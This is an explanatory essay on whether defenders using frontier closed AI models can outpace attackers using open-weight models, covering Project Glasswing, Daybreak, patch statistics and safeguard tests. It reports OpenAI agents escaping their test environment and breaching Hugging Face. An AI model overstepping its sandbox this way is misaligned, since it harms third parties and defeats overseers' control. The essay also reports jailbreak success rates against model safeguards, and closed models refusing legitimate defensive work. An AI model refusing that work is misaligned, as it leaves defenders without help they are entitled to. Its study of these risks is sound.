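# Can defenders with frontier AI stay ahead of hackers who use open-weight models?

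## The question and the background it needs

AI models that can write software can also find security flaws in it. By April 2026 the best of them did this better than all but the most skilled human specialists, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the American AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. A closed model runs only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. An open-weight model can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Closed models have led so far, and open-weight models have reached similar hacking ability some months later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, put that lag at four to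 seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Suppose someone breaks into a hospital's network using an AI model downloaded from a public website. Stronger closed models already exist, and the companies that make the hospital's software may have been using them for months. Can defenders contain the attack because they have access to those stronger models?

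### Two readings of the question

The question has two meanings, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

On the repair reading, stronger models help because defenders had them first. The defenders have already found and fixed whatever the attacker's model can find, so the attack fails or stalls early. AISI has this in mind when it calls the lag "preparation time".

On the comparison reading, the attack on the hospital matters less, because frontier systems can do worse. The frontier is the set of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use them. An episode from the summer of 2026 gives this reading some support. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that OpenAI, the closed developer that makes ChatGPT, was evaluating its own agents when they escaped their test environment and breached the infrastructure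 of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The repair reading is true of the hospital only if four conditions are met before the attacker arrives. A stronger model must be able to find the flaw the attacker uses, someone with access to such a model must have tried it on that software, the software's maker must have written a fix, and the hospital must have installed it. A lead in ability takes care of only the first condition. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a related point in April 2026, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He wrote that judging the risk from an open-weight model as strong as Mythos requires knowing both what the model can do and what state the world's digital infrastructure is in, and that outsiders at the time knew too little about either.

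The comparison reading is a claim about priorities, so it can be true even if the hospital loses all its records. It also leaves out how likely each system is to cause harm. A developer can shut down its own model, but nobody can shut down a criminal's private copy, so the weaker system might still do more harm in total. The comparison reading doesn't seem to answer the hospital's question, but it is more useful to a government deciding which systems to regulate first.

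The two readings can give different answers when the frontier is far ahead, because a wider lead gives defenders more time to make repairs but also increases the damage a frontier system could do if its developer lost control of it. Models that never leave the laboratory can have the same effect. They add to the worst that the frontier could do, but they repair nothing unless the laboratory uses them on other people's software. Such models probably exist at most times. Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that laboratories may reach a given score privately before any public model does.

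### How an intrusion proceeds

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, outlines a typical attack. The attacker picks targets, looks for their weak points, prepares tools, gets in, and keeps access to the network long enough to steal data or destroy systems. Getting in often takes little of the total time. The first machine the attacker reaches may hold nothing of value, in which case the attacker has to spread to others.

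AISI built a simulated network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones" that gives some idea of how long this work takes. In it, a model attempts a 32-step attack on an imitation company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. AISI estimates that the complete attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation starts when the attacker first gains access, and no security staff are watching. In a real network with such staff, each further step gives them another chance to notice the intruder, so they can contain an attack late as well as at the start.

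Attackers often get in, and often spread, by using a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw. A patch is corrected code that the software's maker releases and users install to fix it. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists, usually because the maker doesn't know about it and so has had zero days to prepare. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old zero-day in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported it to the maintainers, who have since fixed it.

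A system remains exposed until its users install the patch, which some do at once and others much later. During this patch gap, the published fix can show a careful reader where the old flaw lies. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have already used AI to analyse vulnerabilities after their disclosure. Other intrusions need no software flaw. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password can log in as that employee, and finding more bugs would not prevent this. The repair reading therefore covers only some of the ways into the hospital, though they are important ones.

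A model that finds software flaws can help both developers and attackers, because both are looking for ways to make a program do what its developer never intended. Once a flaw is found, an attacker needs an exploit that works against one target that hasn't installed the fix, while the developer needs to write a patch that breaks nothing else and then get every user to install it. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side gains more, and think the answer depends in part on who gets access to the models.

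This overlap makes it hard to write good rules for a model. A request to check code for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from a hospital's security staff or from a thief, so a model that refuses the thief may refuse the staff too. When Hugging Face investigated the breach involving OpenAI's models, closed American models declined to help, and the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

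### What publishing the weights changes

The developer of a closed model can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, banning users and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. When OpenAI released its closed model GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the accompanying safety document, OpenAI (2026), described the company's strongest set of safeguards to date. A developer can also restrict a model, or its hacking abilities, to users it has vetted. This is called gated access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in October 2026 it opened three tiers of access to its most capable models for security professionals who qualify.

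These controls do not stop all misuse of closed models, but they give the developer a way to interrupt it. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, to write code that antivirus software will miss. Such malware is easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account.

Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access, and AISI notes that a developer who releases a model's weights loses these options permanently. People can copy the model, share it and run it unobserved on private machines. The released model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone with the weights can often remove them easily, and in AISI's tests of recent open-weight models the safeguards were little obstacle. Among open-weight developers, Z.ai has acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use a model once its weights are public,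 as Axios reported, and Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concedes that "release is irreversible".

Such a developer can reduce the risk mostly before it releases the weights. It can delay the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and let chosen security firms work with the model in the meantime. It can also try to make the model worse at hacking, as the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI did by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test on exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. On these figures, the removal slowed the spread of hacking ability only a little, because it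 lowered the score by about ten percentage points and left the released model almost 48 points above Kimi K3.

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but an ordinary computer cannot run it. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that the download is 1.51 terabytes, so private use takes powerful hardware, owned or rented. That probably deters a casual offender more than an organised group. Computing is not especially expensive for what it buys. At the developer's advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost of one long attempt on its simulated network with GLM-5.2 at about $46.

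The same properties are useful to honest users. They can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. A hospital that is not allowed to send its records or code to an outside company can still examine them with an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights.

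### The releases of 2026

Seven releases come up repeatedly in the argument.

| Model | Developer | Type | Announced or first offered | Weights public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | closed, selected organisations only | 7 April | no |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | 23 April | no |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open-weight | 13 June | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open-weight | 16 July | 27 July |
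| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open-weight | 14 August | after a planned two-week delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open-weight | 23 October | 4 November |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | open-weight | 1 December | 1 December |

The list starts in April because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. GPT-5.5 also became widely available almost at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) dates the release to 23 April, and outside programmers could build on the model a day later. AISI estimated the lag by comparing GLM-5.2 and a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, with closed models from before April. AISI cautions that the estimate does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat the April jumps.

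An attacker who wants a private copy has to wait until the date in the last column. Until then, an open-weight model runs on its developer's service and is, for practical purposes, closed. The wait has been short. Z.ai's subscribers had GLM-5.2 three days before everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported on Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the model became available to download eleven days later, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised that model's weights by 4 November, and Raschka records their release on that day. Amazon (2026) had no waiting period for Ergo. GLM-5.3 is the only model whose developer gave hacking ability as its reason for waiting. Two weeks from its announcement would be 28 August, and Lambert lists it among that month's open-weight releases.

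### Three positions

One position, on which Project Glasswing rests, is that frontier models' lead protects defenders, who can use the strongest models to find and fix the important flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A second is that open-weight models let attackers catch up too soon for this to work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, leaned that way in August when he warned that such models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape" (quoted in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). A third is that open models help defenders and the alarm about them is overstated. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) takes a view close to this, but by the end of October Lambert was asking whether it still held, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

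## The view that the frontier's lead protects defenders

The reasoning behind Project Glasswing predates the project. In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* criticised a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agreed that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure, but she didn't think anyone could withhold that ability indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a level of performance falls fast once one developer reaches it. She wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

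She argues that what a government has to control depends on its goal. To follow progress at the frontier, it can watch the few developers who can afford the largest systems. But if it wants to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to control access to a fixed level of ability, which more people can reach for less money every year. Those controls would have to become increasingly invasive, and they would still become less effective over time.

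### Adaptation buffers

Toner instead proposes using the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet. For cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks to expect, building defensive tools on the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this list does not depend on AI. She offers the suggestions as a sketch because she is not a security specialist.

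Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of equivalent open-weight models, which Toner supports as a temporary measure. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognising dangerous abilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier.

AISI applies much the same idea to hacking when it treats the lag of four to seven months as time to prepare. It also repeats the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Toner had in mind a lag of "months or years", which could allow defenders to do more. They could not retrain every operator of critical infrastructure in four months, but they might have time to search a limited number of widely used programs for flaws, as Anthropic attempted in April 2026.

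### How the head start is supposed to work

The process begins when a developer tests a new model and finds that it is unusually good at hacking. Anthropic found this with Mythos Preview and kept the model from the public. In May, it said it believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and possibly causing severe harm.

The developer then gives the model to defenders it trusts. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation among the partners at the launch of Project Glasswing, and by late May there were about 50. These organisations build or maintain software that many others rely on. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, including hospitals without access to Mythos Preview. The scheme can therefore work without giving every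 defender the model.

The partners search their own code, and Anthropic has searched open-source software itself. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker put up a fake bank website that looked entirely genuine. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms usually reproduces such a problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write and release a fix, as they did for wolfSSL, and users install it. Meanwhile, Anthropic keeps the details private. Under the industry's usual convention, the finder publishes them after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first.

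Once a comparable model is public, a criminal who uses it to search an up-to-date copy of wolfSSL will not find that flaw, though he may find others. The argument requires only that attackers find fewer serious flaws than they would have if everyone had received the model on the same day. It doesn't depend on stopping the ability from spreading, which is its main attraction over the plan Toner criticised. Anthropic expects the danger to be greatest in the interim, while people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. It hopes that developers will later catch most flaws before they ship a program.

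People outside the laboratories also make this case. The blogger jyn argued in September that cheap open-weight models meant Glasswing and its OpenAI counterpart, Daybreak, were running out of time, and that the industry should use frontier models to find and fix what it could in the time left. In jyn's view, deploying the fixes is the hard part. The blogger acknowledged that Anthropic has a financial motive for warning against open models, but agreed with the company anyway.

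### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

After about the first month, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. The 10,000 figure is the best known in the debate, but Anthropic did not say how many of those vulnerabilities the partners had fixed.

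The open-source side of the project is better documented publicly. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75.

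Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of flaws of every severity. Its May totals come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The August totals come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), a critical audit by Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) dates those totals to 26 August. Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November.

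| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 26 August | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 | about 17% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The August row matters most, because the weights of GLM-5.3 were due around 28 August. A month later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that Glasswing had given defenders a head start on models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that such models "have now arrived". If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview, the head start lasted a little under five months. When it ended, maintainers had patched about one in six of the open-source flaws reported to them, and fewer than one in fifty of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found.

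The share of reported flaws with a fix may be even lower than one in six. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report, and in August the ledger showed only 202 fixes, while the dashboard showed 421. By the ledger's count, about 8% of the reported flaws had a fix. Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. The ledger probably runs behind, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 new fixes on the ledger since the previous audit, while the dashboard total had risen by 208. VulnCheck had traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic's work, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger.

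All of these counts track flaws only until the maintainers release a fix. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed but gives no installation figures. The share of flaws fixed on users' machines by the end of August must have been lower than the share patched, but nobody seems to know by how much.

In May Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who review and repair open-source software were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason has since weakened, because by mid-November some serious flaws were past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days before it would publish them.

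Anthropic's own review has also been slow. In August only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, and a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue is no safer than one nobody has found. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this delay by sending the model's findings directly to projects that sign up, without a human check. The maintainers then have to check the findings themselves. VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

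### How much the numbers understate or overstate

The open-source figures are the worst case for the programme, because Anthropic can only ask volunteers to fix their code. Companies that own the code they search have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing code, its customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many by November. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though many of these may be issues no attacker could use. Still, if the Glasswing partners fixed their 10,000 flaws at anything like Mozilla's rate, the project did much more good than the dashboard suggests.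 Anthropic's May update left out the partners' totals, which would settle this.

Claude tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Many of the flaws, both patched and unpatched, are therefore less dangerous than they first appeared. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the project is overhyped. It could also mean that the fixes arrived in time, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

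In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check. If he is right, attackers could already have found the same flaws with commercially available models, and the partners had little head start. But Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. On this evidence, the head start was probably real but smaller than Anthropic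 implied at launch.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Its software identifies how an attacker might reach the most important parts of a program, tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported that access was tightly controlled at first and organisations had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales staff.

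Within weeks OpenAI ran into the same obstacle as Anthropic. It wrote in June that finding vulnerabilities used to be the bottleneck, but defenders now had more of them than they could handle. In response, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced an effort in which security engineers review the model's findings and help maintainers with repairs. More than 30 open-source projects joined, including the programming languages Python and Go. Anthropic likewise said it would shift its support over time from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes deployed.

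OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of restricted access for approved defenders on 10 August. The Blue level offers OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks on security work, and the Red level adds models trained for that work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of advanced security requests, while the general model carried out 2% even with Blue access. Approved defenders can therefore get help that OpenAI refuses to ordinary customers.

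With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI found two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and Google issued a fix. It also found three critical flaws in a popular database, at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system, and more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of another operating system. OpenAI published these results 18 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 were due, while it was still working with partners to repair the flaws outside Chrome. It didn't say how many flaws had been fixed in total, so the table can't compare Daybreak's results with Glasswing's.

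### A lead that keeps moving

The head start from Mythos Preview may have ended in August, but frontier models kept improving. Some people conclude that defenders have a lasting advantage, because whenever attackers get a model for free, defenders already have a better one. Toner describes this argument in a footnote, giving the example of using a GPT-6-level model to defend against hacks by a GPT-5-level one. She thinks this approach can work "to some extent in some cases" and treats it as one part of using an adaptation buffer.

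New models seem to help defenders do work that earlier models couldn't. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, as saying that GPT-5.6-Cyber needed less than a day for work that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. This is a customer's testimonial on the seller's website, so it is weak evidence.

The frontier's moving lead should help most with unreleased software. A developer who checks new code with a stronger model than attackers have can remove flaws before release, so users don't have to install a patch for them. The lead can also help defenders detect intruders. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account, and no software maker had to fix anything first. Defenders may not need to run such a model themselves.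 OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the company supplies its models through security companies whose products many organisations already use.

The lead does less for software already in use. If open-weight models lag closed ones by five months, a flaw that a closed model finds in January must be fixed by June, when an open-weight model will be able to find it. A stronger closed model released in April doesn't extend that deadline, and it finds further flaws that must each be fixed within five months. Defenders stay ahead only if they can get each fix installed within the lag and fix flaws as fast as they find them. Between 26 August and 2 November, Anthropic's models added 11,813 possible flaws to the list, while the number patched rose by 208. Many of the 11,813 may be false alarms or trivial, but the gap is so wide that the claim that the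 lead protects defenders still looks weak for open-source software. To keep defenders ahead, better models would also have to speed up review and repair, as they already seem to do for companies working on their own code.

A weaker model may find flaws that a stronger one misses, so even a constant lead does not fully protect defenders. If GLM-5.3 finds a flaw that Mythos Preview overlooked, Glasswing gave no protection against it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders increasingly come upon the same bugs. This partly supports the view, because repairing what the stronger model finds also removes much of what a weaker one would find later. But it also means that an unrepaired flaw stays secret for less time. Garrity found 18 cases on the ledger in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them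 about it.

Toner herself warned that new techniques could suddenly make models already released much better at hacking, which would shorten the buffer, and that critical infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul in time.

Because of the overlap, Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for three months. It will publish flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they are not, instead of 90 days for both. It will agree to longer schedules where a quick repair is impossible, as with some of the software that runs critical infrastructure.

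## The view that open models let attackers catch up too soon

A hospital that never installs a fix gains nothing from Mythos Preview having found the flaw first. People who doubt that frontier models' lead protects defenders start from cases like this. They point out that an attacker only needs a model good enough to break into one network, even if better models exist.

### Enough ability for the target

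Every target can be thought of as having a threshold, the minimum ability someone needs to break in and do the damage they intend. An attack succeeds if the combined ability of the attacker and their model exceeds this threshold. The strongest model in existence affects the outcome only if somebody has used it to raise the threshold, for example by fixing a flaw or spotting intruders sooner.

The cybersecurity columnist Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks open-weight models are already good enough for a lot of ordinary crime, writing that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". His example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research, which obtained a copy of the man's files, found that he often gave only vague instructions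 and that the AI supplied much of the skill he lacked. Both models came out in late 2025 and had fallen behind the frontier by June 2026. Uren believes the man could by then have easily got the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own hardware. This is plausible, but Uren cites no test of it.

Some people set the threshold lower still. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek said that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software built around it, could break into most networks (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI made the milder claim that criminals don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm, because mid-tier systems already give them a useful advantage over organisations with ageing equipment and inconsistent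 patching.

Tests partly support the argument. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11 of 32, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them. GLM-5.3 went further in different tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

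On these results, an open-weight model working alone falls short of most of the simulated targets. But a criminal who knows how to get past the step where GLM-5.2 stalls can take over there and then hand the work back to the model. In June, Uren similarly doubted that attackers could simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but he thought such models were speeding up the work of those who were already skilled.

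The thresholds also vary widely between organisations. A large bank may apply a fix within days. A trailing-edge organisation, meaning one that adopts security measures late or cannot afford them, may run unpatched software for years. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Even if Project Glasswing raises the average threshold substantially, attackers can choose targets whose thresholds haven't risen.

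Frontier models' lead over open models is still useful to defenders. Supporters and critics of Glasswing disagree about how many targets defenders can secure before attackers have a model good enough to break into them.

### Who is warning, and what they have to gain

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren reads the call as an admission that governments can no longer keep malicious actors from getting these abilities. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other firms published an open letter about the danger to hospitals and water treatment plants. They wrote that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", as quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic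 issue dire cyber threat warning*.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, published his own warning the same month, *The Defender's Window*, which described the Hugging Face breach as a preview of what a typical attacker would be able to do within months. The agents in that breach combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet, so fixing bugs would have dealt with only part of the problem. When Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Several were careless settings, such as one that let strangers forge email from his address. He thought many of them were probably harmless on their own, but that an attacker might combine them.

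Brockman helps to support this view but is less pessimistic. He thinks AI may change the economics of security in ways that "fundamentally advantage defenders", but warns that they have to start now.

In September, a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 were due, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users, though they added that defenders could benefit from the same ability. In one set of 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built working exploits 50 times, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

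Both companies have a commercial interest in these warnings, because they sell access to closed models and may lose paying customers to free weights. Brockman's ten recommendations to defenders repeatedly name OpenAI's products, although he says that competitors' tools would work too. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. Anthropic first objected to open-weight models mainly because of intellectual property theft and only later made safety its main concern, according to The Next Web. Many of the firms that signed the August letter sell security services, so they also profit from alarm.

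These interests are a good reason to check each claim against people who have less to gain, though they don't make the warnings false. The claim that open-weight models are only months behind holds up well. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) relied on AISI's measurements when he wrote in *Import AI 465* that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and openly shared models was shrinking. Government testers and a nonprofit have also found that safeguards on open-weight models are weak. There is much less evidence for the forecast that attacks will speed up. The Five Eyes agencies share it, but by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, as Lambert argued in reply.

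Supporters of the threshold argument also disagree about the remedy. Papadatos thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle and wants governments to tighten security instead, assuming that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos on their desk. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants far more defenders, and the companies that make their tools, to have the strongest models, even if that gives some attackers access. He objects to restrictions on Mythos because attackers can use GLM-5.2 unobserved while most defenders go without the better model.

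### What tests of the safeguards found

Two kinds of test help assess how much an open-weight model's safeguards would hinder a criminal. In one, the tester asks for help with an attack and records whether the model refuses. In the other, the tester tries to get past the refusals and records how often that works.

Open-weight models did badly on the first kind. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be misused. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits. AISI wrote that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". It mentions only occasional refusals,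 all from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Kimi K3 also helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objection when AISI and CAISI tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it was much weaker at these tasks than the leading American models, so its help was less useful to an attacker than a stronger model's would be.

Anthropic ran the second kind of test on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the test, and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the comparison probably makes closed models look safer than they are in use. In the Addis Ababa case, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 flagged a total of ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and the man still got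 help. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Refusals also hinder defenders, as they did Hugging Face, so a low refusal rate isn't purely a defect. Still, open models seem to have much weaker safeguards than closed ones. This difference would probably matter most for attackers who lack the patience or skill to get around a refusal.

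### Why a release cannot be undone

When Far.ai finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can repair it for every user at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists this as one of the powers a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Releasing a safer version later doesn't help much, because criminals have no reason to switch to it.

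A mistake before release is therefore permanent, and pre-release tests can't reliably rule mistakes out. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. The model may also become more dangerous after the tests. People can train it further, including on harmful tasks its developer left out, and Saxe expects compressed versions of GLM-5.2 to run on cheaper equipment than the original.

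Released weights cannot be recalled, but they also don't improve unless someone works on them, while the software they could be used to attack keeps changing. A copy of GLM-5.3 will probably be less useful against an up-to-date system in 2028 than it was in September 2026, because developers will have checked that system with much stronger models. A given release is likely to be most dangerous in its first months, and to remain dangerous longest for organisations that rarely update their software.

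### Cheap attempts

An attacker who doesn't care which hospital it hits can fail often and still profit. AISI estimates that a long run with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so an attacker who succeeds once in 100 tries spends an average of $4,600 per victim. A gang that expects to extort more than that from each victim can keep trying.

AISI compared the prices of open-weight models with those of earlier closed models that performed similarly. The single-task figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

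| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Long attempt on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| Long attempt on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| One short hacking task | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| One short hacking task | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

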